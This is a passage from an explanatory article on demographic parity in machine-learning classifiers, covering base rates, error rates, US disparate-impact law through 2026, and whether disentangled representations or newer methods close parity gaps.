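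| Task | Parity gap, unconstrained | Parity gap, marginal | Parity gap, class-conditional | AUROC, unconstrained | AUROC, marginal | AUROC, class-conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 40 points | 4 | 17 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Dutch census | 30 | 1 | 27 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| US communities | 43 | 5 | 40 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Taiwan credit | 7 | 1 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| COMPAS | 21 | 2 | 10 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
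| Edema | 15 | 1 | 5 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Cardiomegaly | 13 | 1 | 4 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Marginal invariance nearly eliminated the parity gap on every dataset. It lowered AUROC by 0.07 to 0.19 on the tabular tasks but by only 0.01 on the X-rays. Part of the drop in AUROC on the tabular tasks came from constraining the whole representation. On the Dutch data, aligning only the final scores reduced the gap to less than 1 point with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.71 under marginal invariance.

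The scores also became less accurate within each group. In the Dutch data, the marginally invariant model scored women 22 points too high and men 22 points too low. The base rates were 0.20 for women and 0.62 for men, so a model that gives both groups the same average score must have errors that add up to about that difference. Violations of equalized odds grew in four of the seven tasks, with the largest increase in the Dutch data, from 5 to 31 points. They shrank on COMPAS and both X-ray tasks, so a large loss on this criterion is not inevitable.

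A small parity gap does not show that a model has discarded information about the group. Parikh and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which penalises a representation if a second network can predict sex from it. On the edema task, the resulting model had a parity gap of only 7 points, but other networks could predict sex from its representation with an AUROC of 0.95.

Parity achieved at one set of base rates can also disappear at another. The researchers trained models on data with equalized base rates and tested them as the groups' base rates moved apart, without changing what positive and negative cases looked like in each group. The marginally invariant model's parity gap rose from 2 to 19 points. The class-conditional model's parity gap rose from 1 to 32 points, while its equalized-odds gap fell from 5 to 3 points.

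A group's acceptance rate changes with its base rate even if the model stays the same. An auditor who records each group's true-positive and false-positive rates can recalculate the parity gap for new base rates without testing the model again, as long as the distribution of inputs has not changed among the qualified people in each group or among the unqualified people.

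## Judging whether an unequal rate is unfair

An auditor who has measured a parity gap and traced its source still has to judge whether the gap is unfair. The best-known critics of demographic parity consider it the wrong test, but some of their objections apply only when base rates differ between groups.

### Which objections survive equal base rates

Hardt and colleagues object that parity rules out the error-free classifier. This objection does not apply when base rates are equal, but a weaker one does, because parity can still rule out the most accurate classifier the input allows. This happens on the two-bit input with b = q = 1/2.

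Hardt and colleagues also used 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 to estimate how much profit a lender would lose under parity. They modelled a lender that profits from borrowers with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. When the lender set separate cut-offs so that four racial groups qualified at the same rate, it kept 69.8% of the maximum profit. It kept 92.8% under equal opportunity, which requires only equal true-positive rates. But default rates differed between the groups, so these figures do not show how much profit would be lost under parity if base rates were equal.

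They also object that parity allows a firm to accept qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each group. They expect this to happen when a firm has little training data on one group. It can also happen when base rates are equal, as on the form with reversed boxes.

Dwork and colleagues describe a similar case. In one group, the most talented students go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while in the other group the reverse is true. An organisation that doesn't know this and recruits only economists can satisfy parity while choosing the wrong people from the first group. They also describe a firm that interviews the expected share of minority candidates without inviting the strongest ones, then cites the poor results to justify discrimination. In their third example, an employer hires half of the men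 and half of the women but none of the mothers, which shows that parity between two groups does not protect subgroups.

None of these examples depends on base rates. They show that a rule can satisfy parity and still be unfair, but they don't show that a rule with a parity gap is fair.

### What a gap reveals about errors

When base rates are equal, a parity gap is evidence of unequal errors. A group's acceptance rate is its true-positive rate, t, weighted by b, plus its false-positive rate, f, weighted by 1 − b. Subtracting group B's rate from group A's gives

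parity gap = b(t_A − t_B) + (1 − b)(f_A − f_B).

When two groups have equal base rates, the gap between their acceptance rates is a weighted average of the differences in their true positive and false positive rates, so at least one of those differences must be as large as the gap. Equalized odds requires both differences to be zero, so a classifier with a parity gap violates it. An auditor who knows that base rates are equal can therefore detect unequal error rates from acceptance rates alone, without knowing which applicants are qualified.

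Unequal error rates don't always produce a gap in selection rates, because the differences in true-positive and false-positive rates can cancel. On the form with reversed boxes, the true-positive rate is 1 in group A and 0 in group B, and the false-positive rate is 0 in A and 1 in B. If the base rate b is 1/2 in both groups, the gap is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.

The formula also shows who is harmed. For the posterior-matching classifier in the two-bit case with b = q = 1/2, the true-positive rates are 1 in A and 1/3 in B and the false-positive rates are equal, so the whole gap comes from qualified members of B whom the employer turns away. With other inputs, a gap could come entirely from accepting unqualified members of one group at a higher rate. That classifier would satisfy equal opportunity, and the complaint against it would be weaker unless the people wrongly accepted took places from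 others.

Hardt and colleagues argue that the decision-maker should carry this "burden of uncertainty". The employer chose a test that group B cannot read, but qualified members of B are harmed by its errors. If the employer had to satisfy equalized odds with a group-blind rule, it would have to ignore the test, which would give it a strong reason to find one that works for both groups.

### The employer's defence

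The employer can reply that it treats everyone with the same test result alike. Its scores are accurate on average across all applicants, and no other group-blind rule would make fewer mistakes with the same information. The gap can arise without hostility towards group B.

Closing the gap may also require the employer to treat identical test results differently. In the two-bit case, an employer who knows each applicant's group could accept the 50 members of A who pass and 50 of the 100 members of B, chosen at random. Both acceptance rates would then be 50%, which satisfies parity. The employer would expect 50 errors, the same number as if it rejected everyone who failed, but 25 of them would now be unqualified members of B whom it accepted. Applicants who failed would have a one in two chance of a job if they were from B and no chance if they were from A. The rule would give 25 qualified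 members of B a job, but it would still violate equalized odds.

Whether this is unequal treatment of equals depends on what makes two applicants equal. Dwork and colleagues propose that a classifier should treat similar people similarly. They assume a task-specific measure of distance between people and require that two people's chances of acceptance differ by no more than the distance between them. They prove that, for distances between 0 and 1, the largest parity gap this requirement allows is the Earthmover distance between the groups. This is the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to move to give it the same distribution as the other.

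In the employer's original test, 60% of group A and 40% of group B pass. If two applicants are at distance 0 when they have the same result and at distance 1 otherwise, matching the groups means moving 20% of A from a pass to a fail, so the principle allows a gap of up to 20 points. If the distance is instead 0 between equally qualified applicants and 1 otherwise, the principle allows no gap, because half of each group is qualified and nobody has to move.

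The employer and the rejected applicants can thus appeal to the same principle with different measures of similarity. Dwork and colleagues say that the measure should ideally capture the truth, which favours comparing applicants by whether they are qualified, but they accept the best available approximation when the truth is unavailable. The employer's defence therefore depends on whether it could reasonably have obtained better evidence. Even if that defence succeeds, the qualified members of B have still lost jobs for a reason unrelated to their ability.

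### Why statistics cannot settle the question

Some critics say unfairness depends on how group membership influences a decision. In a well-known case, Berkeley admitted a smaller share of women than of men. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and adjusted for department, their acceptance rate was slightly higher than men's.

In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) call department choice a resolving variable if we accept gender's influence on it as non-discriminatory. A prediction shows unresolved discrimination if a chain of causal arrows leads to it from the sensitive attribute without passing through a resolving variable.

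They prove that statistics alone cannot, in general, show whether an optimal predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination. This holds even if everyone agrees on which variables are resolving and knows the full joint distribution of group, target, features and prediction. Their proof uses two causal structures from Hardt and colleagues, which a lending example can illustrate:

- Group affects income, and income alone determines the chance of repayment. The best score is income.
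- Group affects repayment, and people who repay tend to have better financial records. The best score combines the record with the group.

With suitably chosen numbers, both structures produce exactly the same statistics. If income is a resolving variable, only the score that uses the group directly, not the one based on income alone, exhibits unresolved discrimination.

This proof uses very unequal base rates, 88% and 12%, but a simpler hypothetical example works when they are equal. Suppose an employer's files contain a test result and a recruiter's mark that always agree, and a model reads only the mark. Suppose also that everyone accepts the group's influence on the test as legitimate, which makes the test a resolving variable. The same files could arise in two ways. If recruiters copy their marks from the test, the group's influence reaches the model through the resolving variable. If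 recruiters mark applicants on personal impressions and examiners then alter the test results to match, the influence reaches the model without passing through the test.

Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that data can reveal unresolved discrimination under conditions that exclude exact coincidences like these. But they argue that such coincidences arise naturally when people design predictors. Their approach also requires a causal diagram that someone has to defend.

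In the diagram y → x ← s, the group can influence the prediction only through the test result, so whether an unequal rate is unfair depends on whether the test result is a resolving variable. If the employer argues that the job requires fluency in the language of the test, then fluency is part of being qualified, and the diagram needs an arrow from group to qualification. Without that arrow, the employer can only argue that it had no better test. Equal acceptance rates would not establish fairness either, because on the form with reversed boxes, group influences the prediction even when the rates are equal.

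### The four-fifths rule

US employment law has traditionally treated unequal selection rates as a reason to ask employers for a justification. In 1978, four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the highest group rate (EEOC, 2024).

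The employer who accepts 60% of group A and 40% of group B has a ratio of 40/60, or 0.67, which is below 0.8. The Guidelines make an exception for differences that are based on small numbers and are not statistically significant. With 100 applicants in each group, the difference is 2.9 standard errors, so the exception does not apply. With ten applicants in each group, the ratio would be the same, but the difference would be less than one standard error.

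The rule compares selection rates regardless of whether the groups are equally qualified. Qualification matters at the next stage, when the employer has to validate the test, for example by showing that it predicts important parts of job performance. This employer has good evidence, since 80% of those who pass are qualified, compared with 20% of those who fail. But under the Guidelines, employers should also look for alternatives that are about as valid and have less adverse impact, such as a test in both languages. The legal question is then much the same as the moral one, which is whether the employer could have used better evidence.

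The statute behind the Guidelines, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, has a similar structure. A plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact, meaning it disproportionately affects a protected group. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

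An employer cannot always avoid liability by discarding a test with unequal results. New Haven discarded the results of a fire department promotion exam after white firefighters did better than others. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that the city had violated Title VII, because it lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

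### Where the rule stands in late 2026

The federal government now rejects this use of selection rates. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone and push employers towards race-based decisions. The Office reads Title VII as prohibiting only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and it presumes that aptitude tests are job-related. The employer's test would probably be lawful under this standard, unless a plaintiff could identify an equally effective alternative.

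Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She argues that automated screening can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain. She considers disparate-impact law one of the few existing ways to make employers show that a screening tool measures what the job requires. Her argument applies to the hiring case, where the test causes the harm, whether or not anyone intended it.

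The Office of Legal Counsel acknowledged in June that the Guidelines were "still in effect". Its opinion lacks the force of law, so employers can still be liable for disparate impact, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's client note *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). But the EEOC has decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact, according to *The Death of Disparate Impact* by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has also removed references to the Guidelines from the rules for federal hiring.

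The EEOC also plans to rescind its version of the Guidelines and has sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but that no final rule had yet appeared. On that timetable, the four-fifths rule would stay in the EEOC's regulations through the end of 2026. Rescinding the Guidelines would not change Title VII or, according to the EEOC's agenda, how other agencies interpret and apply the Guidelines.

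## Whether disentangled representations close the gap

An employer that cannot get better evidence may still hope to make better use of the evidence it has. Locatello and colleagues suggested that disentangled representations, which store each underlying factor in its own coordinates, might help. In their argument, one part of the representation, r_y, depends only on the target, and another part, r_s, depends only on the sensitive attribute. Since y is independent of r_s,

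P(y = 1 | r_y, r_s) = P(y = 1 | r_y).

The best classifier therefore ignores r_s, just as the employer with a reference letter could ignore the postcode, and it satisfies demographic parity. (The noise in the two parts must also be independent, as the failed uploads showed.) If this worked, developers could avoid a parity gap without recording s, or even without knowing which attribute was sensitive.

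### What a representation can change

A model computes the representation r(x) from the input, so r(x) cannot contain any information about y that x lacks. The posterior given r(x) is the average of η over all inputs that share that representation:

P(y = 1 | r(x)) = E[η(X) | r(X) = r(x)].

If every input has a different representation, this average covers a single input and equals η(x). The best classifier then makes the same predictions from r(x) as from x, with the same parity gap, regardless of how r arranges the information. So if a lossless representation has independent parts r_y and r_s, the best classifier for the original input already satisfied parity.

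Disentangling can therefore change the best classifier's gap only by merging inputs with different posteriors, which discards information about y. Take the two-bit test with b = q = 1/2, together with the reference letter, which is correct for 70% of qualified applicants and 70% of unqualified ones. An employer who uses both and minimises errors accepts everyone who passes the test or has a favourable letter. This rule is correct for 77.5% of applicants and accepts 65% of group A and 50% of group B. A representation that keeps only the letter closes the 15-point gap but lowers accuracy to 70%. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that the best classifier on a disentangled representation may be less accurate than the best one on x.

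Disentangling could also help a suboptimal classifier. A model trained on few examples may fail to separate y from s in a complicated input, even though the input contains enough information to do so. If the representation already separates them, the model has less to learn.

### The 2019 experiments

Locatello and colleagues tested this idea on 12,600 pretrained variational autoencoders from an earlier benchmark. These neural networks compress an image into a short list of numbers and learn to rebuild the image from that list. They were trained without labels, using six methods that encourage disentanglement.

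The seven datasets consisted of images with known factors, such as an object's shape, size and position. For each representation and each pair of factors, the researchers treated one factor as the target and the other as the sensitive attribute. They trained gradient-boosted trees, a classifier that combines many small decision trees, on 10,000 examples labelled with the target. They did not give the classifier the sensitive factor, which was independent of the target.

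Their unfairness score compares the overall distribution of predictions with the distribution for each value of s:

unfairness = average over s of TV(p(ŷ), p(ŷ | s)).

TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For a yes-or-no prediction and two groups, the score is half the parity gap. If g is the gap and q is group A's share of the population, the distances are (1 − q)g for A and qg for B, which average g/2. Most of the factors had more than two values, so the published scores do not convert directly into parity gaps.

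The score, averaged over all pairs of factors, reached 15–25% for the least fair representations on five of the seven datasets. Scores also varied widely between representations of the same dataset, so the choice of representation affected fairness.

They then compared unfairness with six scores for disentanglement. Representations that scored as more disentangled were consistently fairer, except when the score was Modularity. The relationship was strongest for DCI Disentanglement, which uses a random forest to measure whether each coordinate helps predict only one factor. Modularity also measures whether each coordinate depends on at most one factor, but it uses mutual information. Both scores come close to measuring what the theoretical argument requires, so the argument does not explain why DCI Disentanglement tracked fairness well and Modularity did not.

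Classifiers were also more accurate on disentangled representations, and more accurate classifiers were fairer. To adjust for accuracy, the researchers took the five representations closest in accuracy to each representation and subtracted their average disentanglement and unfairness scores from its own. The correlations between disentanglement and fairness generally remained but became weaker. Modularity was again an exception. Other exceptions were the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores on Shapes3D, a dataset of simple three-dimensional scenes, and DCI Disentanglement, the Mutual Information Gap and the SAP score on SmallNORB, a dataset of photographed toys. The researchers warned that a different collection of models might give different correlations.

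In a further test, they picked a dataset, a target and a sensitive factor at random and compared the most accurate classifier with a randomly chosen one. The most accurate classifier was fairer 84.2% of the time. If accuracy and fairness were unrelated, this figure would be about 50%. A developer can choose a model this way using only target labels.

### Whether the experiments illustrate the theorem

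The theorem concerns classifiers that are as good as their input allows, but the experiments do not show that the boosted trees were that good. In four of the datasets, the factors completely determine the image. If no two combinations of factors produce the same image, the image also determines every factor. The best classifier on the raw pixels then makes no errors and satisfies parity.

A short calculation shows how much error the measured gaps require. Let e be a classifier's overall error rate and e_s its error rate among cases with a given value of s. The distribution of predictions can differ from the distribution of targets by no more than the share of wrong predictions, so

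TV(p(ŷ), p(ŷ | s)) ≤ TV(p(ŷ), p(y)) + TV(p(y), p(ŷ | s)) ≤ e + e_s.

If every value of s is equally common, averaging over s gives

unfairness ≤ 2e.

An average unfairness of 15–25% therefore requires an average error rate of at least 7.5–12.5%. When the image determines the target, these errors must come from a representation that lost information or from a classifier that used the representation badly.

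If the representation lost information, the theorem may apply with r(x) in place of x, since r(x) is the classifier's actual input. But to demonstrate this, the researchers would have had to show that even the best classifier on r(x) had a gap. They trained trees on 10,000 examples, so it is unclear how much of the gap would disappear with more data or a more flexible model. Locatello and colleagues list imperfect classifiers as a cause of unfairness separate from the one in the theorem.

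The bound also helps explain the 84.2% result. When the input determines the target and base rates are equal, a nearly perfect classifier must also be nearly fair. On the two-bit test with b = q = 1/2, however, the most accurate group-blind rule has the largest gap. Accuracy is therefore a poor indicator of fairness when the input has lost the information needed to separate y from s.

The other three datasets add random colours, noisy pixels or a patterned background to the images in dSprites, a dataset of simple white shapes. Random colours don't necessarily hide a shape's outline, but heavy noise could make the target ambiguous.

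### An ambiguous factor in dSprites

Even without noise, a dSprites image may not determine its orientation label, because a square looks the same after a quarter turn and an ellipse after a half turn. According to *A Generative Model of Symmetry Transformations* (2024), the dataset has 737,280 images of squares, ellipses and hearts, covering every combination of shape, six sizes, 40 orientations and 32 positions in each direction.

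Several researchers have had to work around this. *Equivariant Disentangled Transformation for Domain Generalization under Combination Shift* (2022) keeps only orientations from 0° to 90°. *DSReg* (2026) also uses only a quarter turn, because otherwise orientation "is not a function of the image". *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) gives the same label to orientations that look identical.

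Suppose the target is whether an object is rotated by less than 90°, and the sensitive attribute is the object's shape. The base rate is 1/4 for all three shapes.

| Shape | Score η(x) | Average score | Share above 0.4 | Share above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 1 for a quarter of images, 0 for the rest | 0.25 | 25% | 25% |
| Ellipse | 0.5 for half of images, 0 for the rest | 0.25 | 50% | 0% |
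| Square | 0.25 for every image | 0.25 | 0% | 0% |

The posterior-matching classifier satisfies parity here because the image reveals the shape, and average scores are always equal when the input reveals s. A thresholded Bayes classifier has a gap at both cut-offs in the table because the image contains more information about a heart's orientation than about a square's.

The same reasoning covers every other pair of factors in dSprites. If orientation is the target, the image determines the sensitive factor, so average scores are equal. If any other factor is the target, the image determines it, so the best classifier makes no errors. The ambiguity of orientation therefore never causes the violation in Theorem 1, although it can cause unequal decisions.

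It could also have affected the 2019 scores, because the trees predicted a single orientation for each image. The most accurate possible classifier of all 40 orientations has an unfairness score of zero with respect to shape if it chooses at random between orientations that look identical, but 33% if it always chooses the smallest angle. Orientation and shape are only one of the 20 ordered pairs of factors, though, so this would add less than 2 points to a representation's average.

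These figures are based on a quarter turn being exactly ten steps of the orientation scale. If the 40 angles include both 0° and 360°, each step is about 9.2° and a quarter turn falls between two steps. Squares about a quarter turn apart would then be near-copies, and a sufficiently precise classifier might tell them apart. The images at 0° and 360° would be identical for every shape, so they would not create a difference between shapes.

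### Learning from pairs of images

The disentanglement scores in the 2019 experiments are difficult to use in practice because they require labels for all the factors, including the sensitive one. The earlier benchmark study had also included a proof that no method can guarantee a disentangled representation from unlabelled images without further assumptions. In response, *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) used pairs of images that share some factors and differ in others, such as two nearby frames from a video of a robot arm.

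The method encodes both images and compares the results coordinate by coordinate. It assumes the coordinates that differ least represent shared factors, and replaces the two values of each with their average. The model therefore has to store whatever changed between the images in the remaining coordinates, and training requires no labels for which factors changed.

They proved that, with unlimited data and a known, fixed number of changed factors, any model of this kind that fits the pairs must be disentangled. The proof assumes a smooth, invertible process for generating images from factors. Invertibility means that the image determines every factor, so the guarantee doesn't cover inputs like the employer's test, which lose information about the target.

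The researchers trained 6,000 models on pairs from five datasets, including photographs of a real robot arm. Models that reconstructed the images better also tended to be fairer, and reconstruction quality correlated with fairness as strongly as the disentanglement scores did. A developer can measure reconstruction quality without labels for y or s. When each pair differed in at most one factor, choosing models by reconstruction quality gave fairer classifiers than choosing the most accurate of the unsupervised models.

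These pairs are artificial, made by changing known factors. Natural pairs may be hard to find for attributes such as sex or race. The theorem requires that, for any factor, there are two pairs whose shared factors overlap only in that factor. If every pair consists of two photographs of the same person, sex is almost always among the shared factors, so comparing pairs cannot single out any other factor.

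### When the target and the sensitive attribute are correlated

All these results assume independent factors and therefore equal base rates. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) proves that if the true factors are correlated, a disentangled model with independent coordinates cannot achieve the best possible fit to the data. Training a model to fit such data therefore favours entangled representations.

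For example, suppose two normally distributed factors have the same variance and a correlation of 0.8. Their sum and difference are independent, so a model that assumes independent coordinates fits the data better by storing the sum and difference, each of which mixes both factors, than by storing the factors themselves.

*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that even with labels for every factor, a model cannot store correlated factors in independent parts of a representation. Forcing the parts to be independent lowers performance. The paper recommends conditional independence instead and finds that the resulting representations perform better when the correlation changes.

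Conditional independence does not bring demographic parity when base rates differ, because a coordinate that tracks y perfectly is then correlated with s.

### One representation for many tasks

A general-purpose representation has to serve tasks its designer did not foresee. *Inherent Limitations of Multi-Task Fair Representations* (Lechner and Ben-David, 2022) proves that no useful representation can guarantee parity in all of them. For any representation that is not constant, there is a population in which some classifier built on it has a parity gap of more than 90 points.

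If a representation is not constant, it must represent some member of A differently from some member of B. In a population made up of equal numbers of people exactly like these two, a classifier can accept all of A and none of B by accepting only people with the first member's representation.

This population is extreme, but Lechner and Ben-David argue that ordinary changes in the population also matter. Two openings for similar jobs can attract different applicants, and a representation that gives parity for one may not give it for the other. Parity is possible if the designer knows the distribution of inputs in each group and that distribution stays fixed.

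Their theorem concerns whether every classifier built on the representation satisfies parity, even one chosen by a malicious decision-maker. They call this adversarial fairness. The 2019 argument needs only what they call accuracy-driven fairness, which concerns the most accurate classifiers. A disentangled representation that includes s cannot be adversarially fair, because a decision-maker who wants to discriminate can read the coordinate for s. It can only help a decision-maker who wants accurate predictions and has no interest in the group.

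Lechner and Ben-David also show why nobody can judge a feature's fairness in isolation. Suppose one coordinate is a fair coin toss and another is the exclusive OR of that toss and s. Each is independent of s, so a developer who checks them one at a time would find nothing wrong, but the two together determine s exactly.

Equalized odds is even harder to guarantee. Lechner and Ben-David prove that, even for a fixed population, no representation can allow perfect accuracy on two different tasks and also guarantee equalized odds for every classifier that uses it in either task. The result holds when the groups' base rates differ in at least one task and the two tasks' labels are not exact opposites.

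### Methods that use the sensitive attribute

Three methods from 2026 separate task information from sensitive information in photographs, tables or medical images. All three need labels for s during training, but not for prediction, so they do not protect against attributes that nobody recorded. None has been tested with exactly equal base rates.

Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRSPLIT*, divide a model's internal representation into a Fair Space, which the classifier uses, and a Sensitive Space, which it never sees. The method assigns each coordinate by comparing two quantities: V_y, how much the coordinate varies among people with the same target, and V_s, how much it varies among people in the same group. It calculates

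V_s / (V_y + V_s)

and puts the coordinate in the Fair Space if a running average of this value is above 0.5. A coordinate with V_y = 2 and V_s = 6 scores 0.75, so it goes to the Fair Space. A further penalty reduces the statistical dependence between the Fair Space and s, using a measure called the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC).

*FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) starts from a frozen image model and trains two small add-on networks, one for the task and one for the sensitive attribute. It adds random noise to the sensitive network's output and gives the classifier both outputs. It also penalises overlap between the two networks and directly penalises any difference between the groups' average scores.

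| Method and task | Base-rate difference | Parity gap, ordinary training | Parity gap, method | Performance, ordinary training to method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairSplit: attractiveness, by sex | 40.0 points | 52.8 points | 18.3 points | 84.5 to 80.4 (average precision) |
| FairSplit: income, by sex | 19.8 | 19.4 | 1.0 | 76.7 to 72.9 (average precision) |
| FairSplit: reoffending, by sex and age | 26.6 | 35.2 | 16.8 | 69.1 to 66.8 (average precision) |
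| FairNVT: smiling, by sex | Not reported | 16.4 | 9.1 | 89.6 to 93.1 (accuracy) |
| FairNVT: big nose, by age | Not reported | 30.8 | 22.9 | 81.2 to 83.4 (accuracy) |
| FairNVT: wavy hair, by sex | About 31 | 37.8 | 30.4 | 84.4 to 87.8 (accuracy) |
| FairNVT: sex, by age | Not reported | 19.5 | 18.2 | 97.3 to 97.7 (accuracy) |

Average precision measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. The attractiveness, smiling, nose and hair tasks use CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The 31-point difference in base rates for wavy hair comes from Shkabrii and colleagues, who used the same attribute in CelebA. FairNVT's remaining gap on this task is therefore about as large as that difference. Accuracy on the last task is 97.7%, so most of the 18-point gap must also come from base rates rather than errors.

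### How much the separation contributes

Shkabrii and colleagues came closest to testing equal base rates in an experiment on smiling. They resampled CelebA to change the difference in smiling rates between women and men while holding the overall smiling rate and the sample size fixed.

| Base-rate difference | Parity gap, ordinary training | Parity gap, FairSplit | Loss of average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
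| 5 points | 4.0 points | 0.7 points | 0.9 |
| 15 | 14.4 | 6.6 | 1.1 |
| 25 | 24.7 | 12.6 | 2.3 |
| 35 | 35.4 | 17.4 | 3.9 |
| 45 | 45.7 | 20.3 | 6.7 |

With ordinary training, the parity gap stayed within about 1 point of the base-rate difference. A smile is easy to see in a photograph, so the input nearly determines the target, and entanglement adds almost nothing to the gap. Most of the gap that FairSplit removed would exist even with an error-free classifier. Removing it is different from closing the gap in the hiring case, where base rates are equal.

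Shkabrii and colleagues also tested which parts of their method mattered on the attractiveness task. Applying the HSIC independence penalty to the whole, undivided representation reduced the gap from 52.8 to 26.6 points. Adding the division and the penalties on the Sensitive Space reduced it to 18.3. About three quarters of the improvement therefore came from the independence penalty alone. When they kept the division but removed the penalty on the Fair Space, the gap averaged 51.7 points and varied widely between runs.

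The gains also depend on accurate labels for s. With 30% of these labels missing, the gap on the attractiveness task was 28.0 points, and with 70% missing it was 46.5. Incorrect labels widened the gap more than missing ones did. When 30% were wrong, the gap was 53.1 points, no better than with ordinary training.

FairSplit comes with a mathematical guarantee, but a limited one. For a classifier that is linear in the Fair Space, the difference between the groups' average outputs satisfies

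difference ≤ c · B · √(K · d) · √HSIC.

Here K is the number of classes, d is the number of coordinates in the Fair Space, B is the size of the classifier's largest weight, and c depends on group sizes and grows as the smallest group shrinks. In this formula, HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances between the coordinates and group membership. If these covariances are all zero, the groups have the same average coordinates, so a linear classifier gives them the same average output. But these outputs are raw scores that the model later converts into probabilities. Groups with the same average raw score can still have different average probabilities or different shares of members above a cut-off.

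The Fair Space still contains information about the group. On the attractiveness task, a separate neural network could predict sex from it with 94.5% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for women and men).

One FairSplit experiment resembles the general-purpose representations that Locatello and colleagues had in mind. FairSplit learned a Fair Space for predicting high cheekbones, froze it, and trained a new linear classifier on it to predict whether a person was young. This second step used no labels for sex, yet the parity gap fell from 21.4 to 9.1 points, while average precision fell from 96.5 to 93.1. Both tasks used the same collection of photographs, so the result does not conflict with the impossibility theorem for changing populations.

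FairNVT has no comparable guarantee, and Tang and colleagues say it does not ensure complete disentanglement. Their tests suggest that separate networks are not enough. On the smiling task, penalising the parity gap in a single task network reduced the gap from 16.4 to 11.1 points. Adding the sensitive network increased it to 14.4, and it fell to 9.1 only with the overlap penalty and noise. On the big-nose task, the full method was more accurate than the parity penalty alone but had a slightly larger gap, at 22.9 points compared with 22.2.

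Tang and colleagues measured how much information about s remained by training another network, the attacker, to predict it. On the smiling task, the attacker predicted sex with 68% accuracy from the task network's output but only 52% from the classifier's combined input. The 52% figure understates how much information about sex the classifier receives, because the combined input contains the task network's output unchanged and an attacker could reach 68% by using only that output. When the researchers averaged 50 noisy versions of the sensitive output, the attacker's accuracy rose to 92.5%.

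Sun, Li and Sun (2026), in *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, use one network with separate outputs for disease and for age, sex and ethnicity. They penalise correlations between the two outputs among patients with the same diagnosis, as well as similarities in how the outputs arrange patients. Training also brings together patients from different groups who have the same diagnosis and similar images.

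Their tests cover four diagnostic tasks, 34,809 images and eight groups defined by age, sex and ethnicity. The full method reduced the average equalized-odds gap from 15.4 points under ordinary training to 10.9, while AUROC fell only from 0.838 to 0.834. Separate outputs without the additional penalties gave a gap of 16.7 points, slightly worse than ordinary training. The full method still left much of the demographic information in the disease output, from which a separate network could predict sex with 82.5% accuracy, down from 86.2%.

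Sun and colleagues did not report demographic parity, equalise disease rates between groups, or give a formal guarantee, so we cannot tell from their result how much the parity gap changed.

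## Enforcing parity and what it costs

Separating task information from group information does not guarantee parity. A developer who needs parity must either find better data or choose a method that enforces it, and the options differ in when they need the sensitive attribute.

| Repair | Needs s in training? | Needs s for each decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Better measurement of y | Only to check the result | No |
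| Group-specific cut-offs | Yes | Yes |
| Group-blind rule with a parity constraint | Yes | No |
| Representation independent of s | Yes | Depends on the method |

### Better measurement

Better measurement can shrink the gap and raise accuracy together, whereas enforcing parity with the same inputs can at best leave accuracy unchanged. On the two-bit test with b = q = 1/2, an employer who accepts everyone who passes classifies 75% of applicants correctly and has a gap of 50 points. If the employer translates the test for a randomly chosen half of group B, another 25 qualified applicants pass, accuracy rises to 87.5%, and the gap falls to 25 points. Translating it for everyone in B removes both the errors and the gap.

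With equal base rates, good enough measurement always closes the gap, because a classifier that is almost always right must be almost fair. If e_A and e_B are the groups' error rates, then

|parity gap| ≤ |b_A − b_B| + e_A + e_B.

If base rates are equal and the employer misjudges at most 1% of each group, the gap is at most 2 points.

A partial improvement carries no such guarantee. On the employer's original test, 5 qualified members of A and 15 qualified members of B fail. Adding an interview that identified only the 5 in group A would raise accuracy from 80% to 82.5% but widen the gap from 20 to 25 points. Identifying only the 15 in group B would instead raise accuracy to 87.5% and cut the gap to 5 points. The employer should therefore look first for evidence about the qualified people its test misses most often.

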